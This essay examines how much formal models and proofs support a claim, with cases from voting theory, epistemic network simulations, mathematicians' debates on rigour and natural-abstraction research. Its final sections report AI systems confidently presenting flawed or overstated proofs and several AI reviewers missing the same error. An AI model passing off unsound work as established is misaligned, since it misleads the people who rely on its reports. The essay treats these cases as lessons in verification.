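Formal methods can also help without modelling anything. Pettigrew (2020), in *Formal Methods*, translates a step in Thomas Aquinas's argument for the existence of God into logical symbols. The step goes from "each thing fails to exist at some time" to "at some time, nothing exists". This is like arguing that because every whole number has a larger one, some number is larger than all of them. The translation shows that the step is invalid in this form, though its premise might support its conclusion in another way.

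When a formalisation is a model, how much it supports depends on what someone wants to claim.

| Claim | What the model provides | What else the claim needs |
|---|---|---|
| Something is possible | A case in which it happens | A reason to think the model's assumptions could all be true together |
| A general claim is false | A case in which the claim fails | A check that the claim was meant to cover such cases |
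| One assumption drives a result | A comparison in which only that assumption changes | Evidence about whether the assumption holds in the target |
| An effect will occur in the world | Conditions that produce the effect | Evidence that the target meets those conditions, or that the effect survives under all the conditions it might meet |

Plato compared a state to a ship and argued that only an expert should steer it. Pettigrew reads Condorcet's jury theorem as an answer to Plato's assumption that experts will always do better than a crowd. If each person is independently right 53% of the time, the majority in a group of about 500 is right roughly 90% of the time, which beats an expert who is right 85% of the time. Plato's assumption was about every crowd, so the answer doesn't depend on whether any actual electorate is like this.

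Condorcet also found a counterexample to the claim that majority voting always produces a sensible ranking. Suppose three people rank job candidates A, B and C. The first prefers A to B to C, the second C to A to B, and the third B to C to A. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the group's preferences form a cycle. The panel can be imaginary because the claim covers every possible panel. If a defender of majority voting restricted the claim to certain kinds of panel, a critic would need an example of that kind. The economist Kenneth Arrow later proved a much more general result, that no voting method for three or more options can meet five conditions that many people find desirable. One is that no single voter always gets their way, and another is that if everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.

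Neither result shows how often such circles occur. If every ranking of three candidates is equally likely, the chance of a circle rises from 5.6% with three voters to nearly 9% with a very large number. Similar results by William Gehrlein in 1983 made people worry that large democracies might be irrational, yet researchers have found few circles in practice. Roussos traces the conflict to the assumption that all rankings are equally likely. Under that assumption, each vote between two candidates is like a fair coin toss, so luck decides the majority however many people vote. But suppose each voter has a 51% chance of preferring A to B, and the same chance of preferring B to C and A to C. In a large enough electorate, the majorities will almost certainly have these preferences too, so there will be no circle. Christian List proved that suitable departures from equal likelihood, however slight,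 make the chance of a circle approach zero as the electorate grows. Roussos calls Gehrlein's finding a "knife edge" result because a tiny change in one assumption reverses it.

Predictions about the world require the most evidence. In a simulation by Cailin O'Connor, Liam Kofi Bright and Justin Bruner, which Pettigrew describes, people of different genders and races bargain over a resource and change their strategies according to what works. People who belong to two disadvantaged groups can end up worse off simply because there are few of them. If people also copy successful members of their own group, the disadvantage grows. Researchers could compare the predictions from each set of assumptions with a real society. Without that comparison, we know only that these causes could produce the disadvantage.

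### When less communication helps scientists

Philosophers have also used models to suggest where to look for an effect. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, call this "how-potentially" modelling. The claim is stronger than "this effect is possible" but weaker than "this effect will occur". They argue that such a model makes a good case for further research if its result is reasonably robust or if we are fairly confident that its conditions hold in the world. Researchers can check the first through robustness analysis, varying the model's assumptions and parameters to see which results survive.

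Their subject is a model that the philosopher Kevin Zollman published in 2007, adapting earlier work by two economists. It can represent a group of doctors who have an old drug, A, that works for half of all patients, and a new drug, B. B's success rate is slightly above one half (0.5 + *d*), but the doctors know only that it is either that or slightly below one half (0.5 − *d*). Each doctor starts with a random degree of confidence that B is better. In each round, she prescribes whichever drug she thinks is better to *n* patients, then updates her confidence using her own results and those of the colleagues she is in touch with.

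If *k* of a doctor's *n* patients recover on drug B, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds that B is better by

$$\left(\frac{0.5+d}{0.5-d}\right)^{2k-n}.$$

Zollman set *d* at 0.001 and *n* at 1,000. Suppose one unlucky doctor sees only 460 recoveries. This multiplies the odds by 0.73, which by itself would lower a colleague's confidence from 0.55 to 0.47 and make her switch to A. If all the doctors share their results, they all see the unlucky batch in the same round. If they are arranged in a ring and each talks only to her two neighbours, just three see it and the rest can keep testing B. Nobody learns anything from prescribing A, whose success rate is already known, so once every doctor prefers A, the group never discovers its mistake.

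Zollman found that groups with fewer connections took longer to agree but were more likely to agree on the better drug. He reported that this held for any parameter setting and concluded that we should prefer communities of more isolated scientists when we want accuracy above all else.

Rosenstock and colleagues ran the model with success rates for B from 0.501 to 0.7, batches from one patient to 6,000, and groups of 4 to 100 doctors, with at least 10,000 runs for each setting. With ten doctors and batches of 1,000, the ring's advantage over the fully connected group was less than two percentage points when B's success rate was 0.51, and had disappeared by 0.525. The advantage grew with smaller batches and shrank with larger groups. With 100 doctors and a success rate of 0.501, the ring found the better drug in 100% of runs and the fully connected group in 99.12%. But the ring took 1,977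 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the fully connected group.

When B's success rate is 0.501, a batch of 1,000 patients has fewer than 500 recoveries about 46% of the time, which favours the wrong drug. Ten batches combined still do so about 42% of the time. At 0.525, a single batch is misleading only about 5% of the time, and ten combined almost never are. Isolation protects a group from misleading data, so it helps little when such data are rare. The effect is therefore confined to small groups that collect little data at a time and compare nearly equal options. Rosenstock and colleagues never saw it reverse in this model, and they acknowledge that it may persist elsewhere but be too small to detect.

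They also tested Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman's model, in which scientists sometimes try the option they think is worse. The ring did better when scientists rarely did this, and the fully connected group did better when they did it often. Both differences shrank as the better option became easier to recognise. These results support the claim that communication structure matters mainly when a question is hard more strongly than the claim that less communication is good.

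The abstract of a preprint, *In Epistemic Networks, is Less Really More?* by Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner (2016), called reducing connections "a robustly poor recommendation". The published paper lowers confidence in the effect only "to some degree", partly because another model and two experiments point to something similar. This more cautious conclusion seems better as a claim about real science. Most of the settings they tried show no effect, but it doesn't follow that most real research falls under those settings. Scientists may settle easy questions quickly and spend much of their time on hard ones. Counting parameter settings to estimate how common an effect is has the same weakness as counting reassignments of rewards to estimate how common power-seeking is.

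Even for hard questions, scientists have alternatives to talking less. Rosenstock and colleagues point out that a group can also avoid settling too early by testing both options for longer, or by requiring more data before abandoning one, without anyone having to ignore good evidence.

### Mavericks, followers and a coding error

In *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, Weisberg and Muldoon (2009) ask whether science benefits when researchers choose their projects in different ways. They represent a research topic as a landscape, a grid of 101 by 101 squares with two smooth hills on a flat plain. Each square represents an approach to the topic, including its questions, instruments, methods and background theories, and its height represents the significance of what that approach would reveal.

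Simulated scientists start on the plain and follow one of three rules. "Controls" work alone and try to move uphill. "Followers" favour approaches that others have tried, and "mavericks" avoid them. Weisberg and Muldoon reported that populations of mavericks vastly outperformed the others. They also reported that adding mavericks to followers made the followers more productive, which made mixed populations ideal for many kinds of research.

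In *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015) were suspicious of the controls' results. Ten agents that wandered at random until they reached a hill, and then climbed it, found both peaks in 249 steps on average, while ten controls had taken 6,075. Alexander and colleagues read the original code and found that controls on the plain stood still 98% of the time. The followers' code contained "greater than or equal to" where the published rule had "greater than". A lone follower on the plain would therefore step onto a new square, step back because the previous square was equally good, and keep moving between the two forever.

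With the rules corrected, the results were very different. The last column gives the share of the two hills that the agents had explored after 500 steps.

| Population | Runs that found both peaks | Mean steps to find both | Hills explored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mavericks | 75% | 121 | 9% |
| 10 followers | 79% | 123 | 7% |
| 10 controls | 100% | 107 | 27% |
| 200 mavericks | 100% | 49 | 51% |
| 200 followers | 100% | 43 | 29% |
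| 200 controls | 100% | 33 | 89% |

The stimulating effect disappeared too. A hundred followers alone explored 23% of the hills in 1,000 steps. When Alexander and colleagues added 50 mavericks, the followers explored 21% and the mavericks 19%. The mixed population explored more only because of what the mavericks explored themselves. A population can also do well without variety. A hundred identical agents that steered away from nearby agents typically found both peaks in 37 steps, compared with 54 for a hundred mavericks.

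In a simulation, the code takes the place of a derivation, so someone has to check it before robustness analysis is worth much. If Weisberg and Muldoon had tried many other population sizes with the same code, the followers in their model would still have stepped back and forth. The corrected results don't show that variety among scientists is useless, and Alexander and colleagues don't claim that they do. Thoma (2015), in *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, also criticises the original modelling choices, but presents a different landscape model in which dividing labour between explorers and followers is beneficial, with one restriction.

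### Why agreement between similar models may count for little

Even with correct code, the shape of the landscape would still have been an untested assumption. On a smooth hill, neighbouring approaches have similar values, so an approach near a colleague's success is probably good too. Alexander and colleagues built other landscapes, in which a scientist holds a set of beliefs and the value of each belief depends on some of the others. If changing one belief could alter that value in any direction, copying colleagues' successful changes made almost no difference. With 96 beliefs that each depended on four others, the average score was 0.70 without copying and 0.72 with it. A change that helps one scientist may not help another with different beliefs. But when similar belief sets had similar values, copying reduced the average number of steps from 998 to 278.

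Suppose someone tested the benefits of copying by moving the two hills, doubling the size of the grid and adding more scientists, and found that copying helped every time. If copying helps because the hills are smooth, all these models would give that result even if real research landscapes were rugged. Evidence supports a claim only if we would be less likely to see it if the claim were false, so adding more models that share a doubtful assumption does little to support the claim.

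In 2010, for example, Zollman represented the scientists' beliefs in a more sophisticated way and again found that groups with fewer connections were more accurate. This was good evidence that the result didn't depend on how he represented beliefs. But he again set the success rate of the better option at 0.501, so the two results couldn't show that the effect fades when the options' success rates are further apart.

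The claim that communication matters mainly for hard questions has a similar limit. It held in both models that Rosenstock and colleagues tested, but the scientists in those models choose between only two options and share their results honestly. When Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner added agents who only wanted to sway their colleagues, groups with more connections did better. Anyone applying any of these models to a field with commercial sponsors should probably vary the assumption of honesty before trying more values of *d*.

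## How much rigour to demand, and when

Checking definitions, assumptions, proofs and code takes time. An author who checked everything before publishing might never share a half-formed idea that others could improve, but readers who accept unchecked work may build on something false. Mathematicians argued publicly about this trade-off in 1993 and 1994. Thirty years later, AI alignment researchers had much the same argument about John Wentworth's work on natural abstractions.

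### Jaffe and Quinn on speculation

The argument among mathematicians began with *Theoretical Mathematics*, a paper by the mathematical physicist Arthur Jaffe and the topologist Frank Quinn (1993). They divide mathematical work into two stages. First people make guesses and outline reasons for them, and then they correct the guesses and prove them. Jaffe and Quinn call the first stage "theoretical mathematics", by analogy with theoretical physics, and compare proof to experiment.

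They were worried about a new group of theorists, physicists working on string theory and related subjects. These physicists had few experiments to test their ideas against and were instead making striking claims about pure mathematics, often without proofs. Some mathematicians had begun to imitate the physicists.

Jaffe and Quinn praise the Weil conjectures and the Langlands programme, which everyone understood to be speculative and which left the main credit to whoever found the proofs. They object when people present speculation as established and claim the credit for it. The Italian school of algebraic geometry collapsed after a generation of brilliant but loosely argued work, and in 1946 André Weil still felt he had to defend his interest in the subject.

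In 1973 two respected mathematicians, Dobrushin and Minlos, announced a result in quantum field theory that Jaffe had been trying to prove. Two years later they had given no sign of a proof, so Jaffe and two colleagues went back to the problem and eventually found two proofs. A couple of years after that, Dobrushin and Minlos retracted their announcement.

Jaffe and Quinn say that straightforward mistakes do less harm. Max Dehn published a faulty proof of a lemma about three-dimensional spaces in 1910. Someone found the error, and mathematicians had come to regard the lemma as an important conjecture by 1957, when the first correct proof appeared.

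Much of the damage comes from how mathematicians give credit. They don't usually reward two people for the same result. Someone who proves "a conjecture of X" becomes known for it, but someone who fills in the details of "a theorem of X" gets little recognition, however hard that work is. Once X has claimed the theorem, few people want to do the remaining work, and nobody knows which parts they can safely use. Jaffe and Quinn also worry about students who copy the glamorous style of a speculative mathematician without the disciplined training behind it.

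They propose three main rules:

- Authors should acknowledge when their work is speculative and incomplete, and leave a major share of the credit to those who prove it.
- They should write "conjecture" instead of "theorem", "predict" instead of "show", and "supporting argument" instead of "proof". Ideally the title should include a warning too, so that it appears wherever people cite the paper.
- Journals should publish announcements of results only as summaries of full papers that a journal has already accepted.

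### Replies from other mathematicians

The journal's editor, Richard Palais, sent advance copies of the paper to people named in it and to others with known opinions. He therefore warns readers in *Editor's column* not to treat the replies as a referendum.

In *Responses to "Theoretical Mathematics"*, the geometer Michael Atiyah agreed that mathematicians should distinguish proofs from heuristic arguments. But he found the attitude of "Theoretical Mathematics" "too authoritarian" and thought its view of mathematics would condemn the subject to "an arthritic old age". He thought mathematicians had to be free to explore new ideas, even though these are often dubious while people are still developing them. He also disagreed about who deserves credit, and gave the example of William Hodge, whose proof of his theorem on harmonic forms was faulty because he didn't understand the necessary analysis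 well enough. Others later gave correct proofs, but mathematicians still honour Hodge for the idea.

Jaffe and Quinn, in *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, accept that suppressing speculation would be disastrous, but they don't see why labelling it would suppress it. The two sides seem quite close on this point and disagree more about who needs protection. Jaffe and Quinn note that few respondents had personally been bothered by the problems, and suggest that very able mathematicians can sort good speculation from bad. The historian Jeremy Gray pointed out that researchers far from the main centres don't know how much the experts discount a given claim. Jaffe and Quinn add that later generations are in the same position, because they must rely on what earlier mathematicians wrote.

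Gray also pointed out that labels can't help when authors sincerely believe they have a proof and referees who share their intuitions agree. Weierstrass and Hermite judged Henri Poincaré's prize-winning essay on celestial mechanics and missed a major mistake, which Poincaré found himself. Gray also feared that a respectable category of "theoretical" papers would tempt good mathematicians to publish before they had tried their hardest to find a proof, even though they are often the most likely to find one.

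Morris Hirsch described a use of mathematics that resembles much formal philosophy. Someone tells a story about a real system in mathematical language, assuming along the way that a series converges or that some variables are independent. Hirsch thinks it often doesn't matter whether anyone could make this rigorous, because the author only wants to make a view plausible and perhaps suggest an experiment. This is a good defence of exploratory work when someone can do the experiment, but a weaker one in a subject like decision theory, where people disagree about what would count as evidence.

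James Glimm, who had worked with Jaffe on the quantum field theory result, wanted work that combines two disciplines to meet the standards of both. He argued that a scientific conclusion is correct only if both its hypotheses and its reasoning are valid. By this standard, a formal result about AI agents needs a correct proof and evidence that its assumptions are true of AI agents.

### Thurston on understanding

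Jaffe and Quinn had also criticised William Thurston, who had announced a theorem about the geometry of a large class of three-dimensional spaces. They called it a grand insight, but said he never fully published the proof and that the claim hindered many researchers rather than inspiring them.

Thurston (1993), in *On proof and progress in mathematics*, replies that mathematicians should instead ask how they advance human understanding, and that theorems are only part of the answer. When Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a massive computer calculation to prove that four colours are enough for any map, many mathematicians were dissatisfied. Thurston thinks that few of them doubted the theorem, and that they wanted a proof people could understand.

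He supports this with two episodes from his career. As a young man he quickly proved several dramatic theorems about structures called foliations, and published at least the most important ones in respectable papers. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were advising students to avoid the subject because Thurston was "cleaning it out". He believes many interesting questions remained, but his papers were hard to read for anyone without his background, and newcomers saw little credit left to earn. If he is right, mathematicians can abandon a field even when its main theorems have published proofs.

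With three-dimensional spaces he did the opposite. He spent most of his time teaching people how he thought about the subject, and sent notes to about 1,200 people. At a workshop in 1980, he could explain some parts of the proof to topologists in two minutes but needed an hour to prepare the analysts for them. For other parts, the topologists had more difficulty than the analysts. So how much detail a proof needs depends partly on who is reading it. He was slow to publish, which left others room to find and publish their own proofs, and he says that the field thrived.

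Thurston insists that he had a complete proof and had tested it carefully, so he isn't a good example of someone who publishes guesses as theorems. But he is judging his own work, and Armand Borel, who disliked Jaffe and Quinn's rules, still thought a lack of solid proofs had probably harmed Thurston's programme.

Thurston also cited Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which experts had come to believe was basically correct long before anyone could check the details. Jaffe and Quinn replied that in December 1993 the details were still inconclusive. Wiles had to repair a serious gap, with Richard Taylor's help, before he published the proof in 1995. The experts were right that the approach would work, but nobody had a proof until that gap was repaired.

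Thurston wanted mathematicians to maintain their standards and write clearer, simpler proofs, so that weaknesses would be easier to spot. He also accepted that people sometimes need a validated result they can rely on without learning the proof. Jaffe and Quinn had such readers in mind.

### How far mathematicians agree

Neither side can be assumed to represent mathematicians in general. In *As Thurston Says?*, Hanna and Larvor count more than 900 citations of the various editions of Thurston's essay. They warn philosophers and educators against using isolated quotations from famous mathematicians as evidence of how most mathematicians work.

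Experiments suggest that opinions about proofs vary a lot. In *Diversity in Proof Appraisal*, Inglis and Aberdein asked mathematicians to assess a single proof from a collection of famously elegant ones. Hanna and Larvor report that the 112 participants fell into three groups. One group found the proof beautiful, precise and useful, another found it useful but neither beautiful nor precise, and the third gave it low marks for everything. In a follow-up study, pure mathematicians who knew which book the proof came from rated it more beautiful, on average, than those who didn't.

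An author's reputation may affect readers' evaluations of an argument as well as their tastes. *The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof* reports interviews with nine mathematicians, whose opinions of identical arguments changed depending on whether the supposed author was a student or another mathematician. The sample is small, but the finding is a reason to be careful with a new field in which readers know the authors personally.

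Journals reduce these differences but don't remove them. Greiffenhagen interviewed 95 editors of mathematics journals and found that mathematicians value peer review because it "adds a bit of certainty", although they know it doesn't guarantee correctness. Referees can disagree about whether the gaps in an argument are too large for it to count as a proof.

But mathematicians do agree about typical proofs, as they did in Weber and Czocher's survey. Mathematicians in an established field can therefore often leave "rigorous enough" undefined, because they have learned to recognise it from examples. Researchers still looking for definitions of "agent" or "abstraction" have few typical proofs to learn from, so they have more need to explain exactly what they think they have shown.

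### The critique of natural abstractions

Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that many different minds, including people and AI systems, learn much the same high-level concepts. He proposed that these concepts depend on information repeated in many places in the world. For example, you can estimate how fast a gear is turning from any small patch of it, but you can't work out the exact motion of one of its atoms from a patch on the other side.

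Wentworth developed these ideas in online posts that relied on examples and proof sketches. In 2023 Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner published a long review, after checking with him that they had understood his ideas. They divided the hypothesis into nine claims and gave formal statements and full proofs of two theorems that Wentworth had only sketched about a year and a half earlier.

One was the "telephone theorem", which resembles the game where people whisper a message along a line. Let $X_0$ be the original message and $X_t$ what the person at position *t* hears. Each person knows only what the previous one whispered, so the information about the original can't increase:

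$$I(X_0;X_1)\ \ge\ I(X_0;X_2)\ \ge\ I(X_0;X_3)\ \ge\ \dots\ \ge\ 0.$$

A quantity that never rises and can't go below zero must level off. Each whisper far enough along the line therefore passes on almost all the information that is left. The theorem makes this precise by showing that the probabilities one would assign to the original message, given what the latest person heard, converge as the line gets longer.

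The other theorem concerns large systems in which each part interacts directly with only a few others. If a short summary captures all the system's information about some unknown quantities, then most of the system's probability distribution has a relatively simple form. Wentworth hoped to connect this to abstractions and in 2022 mentioned a proof of the connection. He later told the reviewers that the proof was wrong and that he thought the claim was 80% likely to be false.

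Chan, Lang and Jenner's main objections concerned what the theorems showed about the hypothesis. The telephone theorem describes only what happens at infinite distance. Suppose a "yes" or "no" message is passed along a line of people, each of whom gets it wrong 1% of the time. The tenth person's version matches the original 91% of the time, but the 500th person's matches it about half the time, no better than a guess. The theorem correctly implies that nothing survives in the limit, but it doesn't help much to describe what the tenth person knows. Most useful concepts are like the tenth person's message. For example, the speed of a gear matters to someone standing a few feet away, but noise would erase that information long before it could matter in another galaxy.

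The definitions also depend on which variables one uses to describe a system. Suppose the positions of two particles, $X_1$ and $X_2$, follow a joint normal distribution with equal variances and a correlation of 0.8. Each position then provides about 0.74 bits of information about the other, so the pair contains redundant information. But we could equally well describe the particles by the sum and difference of their positions. For these,

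$$\mathrm{Cov}(X_1+X_2,\;X_1-X_2)=\mathrm{Var}(X_1)-\mathrm{Var}(X_2)=0,$$

and under a joint normal distribution this means that the sum and the difference are independent. The redundancy has disappeared, although the particles are the same. Chan, Lang and Jenner gave a similar example and pointed out that physicists often use both kinds of description.

They also noted that the theorems measure information but not how hard it is to extract. Some functions scramble a message so that no feasible computation can recover it, even though the scrambled version determines the original exactly. Two minds could share all their information in this sense and still not understand each other's concepts.

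Another gap was that the theorems don't limit how large the summaries can be, even though Wentworth had said it was basically proved that distant parts of the world have small summaries. The reviewers thought the summaries probably were small, based on examples and intuition, but they objected to presenting the theorems as the reason to believe it.

Finally, they worried about the lack of experiments. Wentworth had started developing the theory to test the hypothesis, and three times in 2021 he had seemed optimistic about running experiments soon. Nearly two years after he announced the project, nobody had run a major test.

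### Wentworth's reply

Wentworth defended his style with the rule "only add formality when it's the right formality". He had written proof sketches at the level of precision he expected to carry over to the final theory. He thought academic incentives push people to make their work easy to defend, so they adopt arbitrary definitions that allow a complete proof but don't match reality well. He was trying to find the right pieces of the theory quickly, and thought he could work on defensible proofs once he had all the pieces.

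He agreed with much of the critique. He accepted that the results ignored how minds represent abstractions and relied on infinite limits, and he had been working on both problems. He also admitted that he had been overexcited about the size of the summaries. His experiments were some fairly simple checks on neural networks that read handwritten digits.

He disagreed about the choice of variables. He argued that because physical influences are local, there is a strongly preferred way to divide up the world, and it excludes variables that mix the states of distant places. One reviewer was sceptical, because a centre of mass combines the positions of many particles yet seems a reasonable variable. And if one allows small local changes of variables, a long series of them can end up mixing many variables at once.

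The reviewer sympathised with the rule about formality, because proving theorems in the wrong setting doesn't help much. But he hadn't realised that Wentworth saw the results this way, since most of the posts suggested that much of the theoretical work was done. He also thought greater precision would help Wentworth reach true and useful results sooner. Someone who avoids it may think about important problems for years without producing anything others can use. Wentworth answered that the reviewer's instincts might be better than his own, because extending the results to finite cases had been harder than he expected.

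Wentworth's rule seems right about proofs but not about theorem statements. Proving a theorem about the wrong definition can waste months. But a warning that a theorem applies only in an infinite limit takes one sentence, and readers need it even if the definitions are provisional.

### Soares's review

Nate Soares, who helped develop functional decision theory, independently reached a similar view. He had studied Wentworth's work the year before and had once questioned him throughout a journey of about 36 hours.

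Soares shared Wentworth's hope and explained it with a box of gas. After a long time, even a superintelligence couldn't predict the speed of one molecule much better than we can, unless it could simulate the whole history of the gas almost perfectly. Otherwise it could do no better than use the average energy, so any mind that understands gases would need something like the concept of energy. Knowing whether "tree" and "window" are like this too would be very useful.

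Soares thought he had found a counterexample to one of Wentworth's theorems, but then learned that the theorem requires infinitely many variables. The world has only finitely many windows, so he couldn't see what the theorem implied about them. Wentworth had said that he was aiming for a physicist's virtues rather than a mathematician's. Soares replied that physicists often use equations that work well in finite cases and ignore problems at infinity, whereas Wentworth's theorem worked at infinity and had no interesting consequences for finite cases.

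Soares refuted a different claim with a small example. Wentworth had argued that markets are a better model of intelligence than single agents, partly because a market can pass up a guaranteed gain without having circular preferences. Suppose someone offers Alice and Bob a deal in which Alice loses $1 and Bob gains $3, and Alice refuses. The next deal would give Alice $3 and cost Bob $1, and Bob refuses. Accepting both deals would have left each of them $2 better off. Soares pointed out that two capable people would accept both and, if necessary, pay each other to even things out. He had made the objection several times in abstract terms without success, but Wentworth changed his mind during the conversation after hearing the example.

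Soares objected most strongly to how Wentworth had presented his results. When an author says that a theorem shows something, readers trust that the author could trace the claim back to the mathematics, and Soares thought that overselling weakens this trust. But one commenter, who had asked Wentworth about his progress every month or two, had always understood that the mathematics was tentative. Soares agreed that Wentworth had given caveats but still thought that he had oversold the results.

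This disagreement fits Gray's point about researchers far from the main centres. Someone who could talk to Wentworth regularly knew how much weight to put on the theorems, while readers of the posts had to guess. One of the people who wrote the 2023 critique later explained that some junior researchers had too optimistic a view of the programme, and that correcting this was an important reason for writing it.

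### Asking for more as more depends on a claim

One way to decide how much rigour to demand is to ask for more as other people start to rely on a claim. Jaffe and Quinn compare mathematics to a tree whose only living parts are the leaves and a thin layer around the trunk and branches. Speculation belongs to the living part, but the dead wood supports the tree, so they want mathematicians to make sure results are sound before adding them to the dead wood. Thurston's remark about people who need to rely on a result without learning its proof supports the same policy.

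For the cases in this and earlier sections, the policy might look like this:

| What someone wants to do | What they should ask for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Discuss an idea or improve its definitions | A clear account of what the author has proved and in which cases | Wentworth's early posts |
| Spend months trying to prove a claim | A precise statement and a serious search for small counterexamples | The natural latents conjecture |
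| Use a result in another proof | A complete proof that an outsider has checked | The resampling theorem |
| Make a decision about a real system | Evidence that the assumptions hold there, as well as a sound argument | The off-switch game |

The failed resampling theorem is a good argument for this policy. An outside check would have been well worth the effort before Wentworth and Lorell built on the theorem, but checking every idea in Wentworth's early posts that way would have been excessive.

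The policy needs some additions, because an unproved claim can do harm even if nobody builds on it. Dobrushin and Minlos's announcement delayed work by others, who thought the problem was already solved. Requiring a complete proof before the announcement would have prevented this, but labelling the claim as unproved would also have helped, with much less effort on their part. Labels and fair credit therefore seem worth demanding from the start.

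Authors also can't foresee every use of their work, and readers may ignore a clear label, as some did with Turner and colleagues' conjecture about power-seeking. So the people who use a claim must take some of the responsibility for checking it, especially if they use it for something its author never intended. This also helps with honest mistakes, because an author convinced by a faulty proof won't label it as speculative, but someone about to rely on it has a reason to check.

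More rigour doesn't always mean more proof, either. An experiment would probably be more useful than a better bound in Lorell's theorem for finding out whether a particular neural network uses natural latents. Glimm's standard helps here because it draws attention to whichever has weaker support, the hypotheses or the reasoning.

Proofs have also become easier to get since Wentworth defended his sketches in 2023. If AI models can often supply missing proofs, as they did for Lorell, authors will have less excuse for leaving an important step unproved. But they will still have to choose the right definitions, and they may be more tempted to settle for the wrong ones when proofs are easy to get.

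## Judging a proof one cannot check

People who are about to rely on a formal claim have good reason to check it, but most of them can't. Some lack the training to follow the proof, and others don't have the weeks it would take to learn a new set of definitions. They can still look for signs that the claim is sound. A sign is useful if right claims show it more often than wrong ones do, and these six seem to qualify:

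- The author states exactly what the claim is and which cases it covers.
- The author marks the steps that nobody has proved yet.
- The author describes a case that would show the claim to be wrong.
- Named people have gone through the argument and say which parts they checked.
- The author has corrected earlier mistakes in public.
- Other people have used the result successfully.

None of these is conclusive. The resampling theorem about natural latents was stated precisely, with an exact bound, and was still refuted. The bound did make it easier to refute, because one example with a ratio above nine was enough. If Wentworth and Lorell had claimed only that resampling roughly preserves redundancy, the argument might have gone on for months.

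Successful use can mislead people about whether a theorem is sound when they are using something other than the theorem. Engineers trained networks with Adam for years while its convergence proof was wrong, but they were relying on the method, not the proof. But public corrections can look worse than they are. Most long technical work contains mistakes, so a lack of corrections may only mean that nobody has looked for them.

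### Notation, length and confidence

A long paper full of formulas used to show at least that its author had spent a long time learning to write such papers. Language models can now produce notation, length and a confident tone in minutes, so wrong claims can have all three as easily as right ones.

In early 2026 eleven mathematicians set AI systems ten research problems whose solutions nobody had published, in a project called First Proof. According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, the organisers found that the systems confidently produced proofs for all ten, of which two held up under expert review. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) reports that seven of the ten problems in the second batch received a passing solution from at least one of four systems. Experts were still needed to identify those seven.

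Tao also thinks that a proof can be "too slickly written". When people write up a proof, they usually leave traces of the parts they found difficult, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, which show a reader where to slow down. AI systems tend to dwell on trivial steps and pass quickly over the most interesting ones, so a polished proof can be harder to check than a clumsy one.

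Confident claims can also be wrong about what a result means. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, replied that "open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found solutions in existing papers that Bloom had missed, which was useful. People could discover the mistake by asking Bloom, without reading a proof.

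Peer review is a better sign of correctness than a confident tone, but it can fail for similar reasons. The physicist Steve Hsu announced that *Physics Letters B* had published an article of his based on original work by GPT-5. Jonathan Oppenheim, also a physicist, examined the article and concluded that its ideas were incorrect. *Theoretical Physics Slop*, a post on Peter Woit's Columbia University blog, quotes Oppenheim's warning about papers that pass peer review because they look technically correct and results that impress people because the formalism is sophisticated.

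One commenter on Woit's post said that Hsu claimed to show one thing but used criteria for showing another. If so, the paper would fail even if all its calculations were right, because they wouldn't support its claim. Another commenter thought it harsh to call the paper nonsense, but hadn't read it in detail. A third complained that Hsu had acknowledged peripheral uses of the model in the article but described its main role only in a separate paper. Woit was scathing, but he pointed to Oppenheim's analysis rather than giving his own. So although the paper had several critics, Oppenheim's analysis is the only detailed check that Woit cites.

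### Independent readers and shared blind spots

Suppose that 5% of claims of some type are right, and that a reader catches 70% of the wrong ones and never rejects a right one. Out of 1,000 claims, all 50 right ones pass, along with 285 of the 950 wrong ones. A claim that passes is therefore right with probability 50/335, or about 15%.

A second reader raises the probability from 15% to about 37% if the two are independent, meaning that the second is as likely to catch the errors the first missed as any others. If the second reader has exactly the same blind spots, the same 285 wrong claims pass again and the probability stays at 15%, just as jurors who all copy one leader are no more reliable than the leader alone.

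More generally, if a share *π* of the claims are right and each of *k* independent readers misses a share *m* of the wrong ones, a claim that passes them all is right with probability

$$\frac{\pi}{\pi+(1-\pi)\,m^k}.$$

The result depends heavily on the share of claims that are right to begin with. If that share were half, a single reader would raise the probability to 77%. So it makes sense to check how an author's earlier claims turned out before deciding how many readers a new one needs.

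Several AI systems reviewing one another probably fall between the two extremes. Suppose that 190 of the 950 wrong claims contain an error that no current system would notice, and that each system independently catches seven-eighths of the rest. One system alone then catches 70% of the wrong claims. A dozen systems can't raise the probability that a claim which passes review is correct above 21%, because the 190 always pass. Adding a reader who catches 70% of those 190 would raise that probability more than adding the other eleven systems did.

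| Who has read the claims | Right claims that pass | Wrong claims that pass | Chance that a passing claim is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| One reader | 50 | 285 | 15% |
| Two independent readers | 50 | 86 | 37% |
| Two readers with the same blind spots | 50 | 285 | 15% |
| Twelve AI systems that share some blind spots | 50 | 190 | 21% |
| The twelve systems and one independent reader | 50 | 57 | 47% |

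Something like this seems to have happened with a proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for over 55 years. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes how twelve rounds of checks by two Claude models and a GPT-6 system found no error in an early draft. OSVerify, a review tool running on an older OpenAI model, then found an error that affected three places. If the rounds had been independent and each had a 70% chance of catching such an error, the chance of all twelve missing it would have been about one in two million. OSVerify's makers chose this example, so it can't show how often such misses happen, but twelve misses in a row are hard to explain unless the checks shared a blind spot or were very weak.

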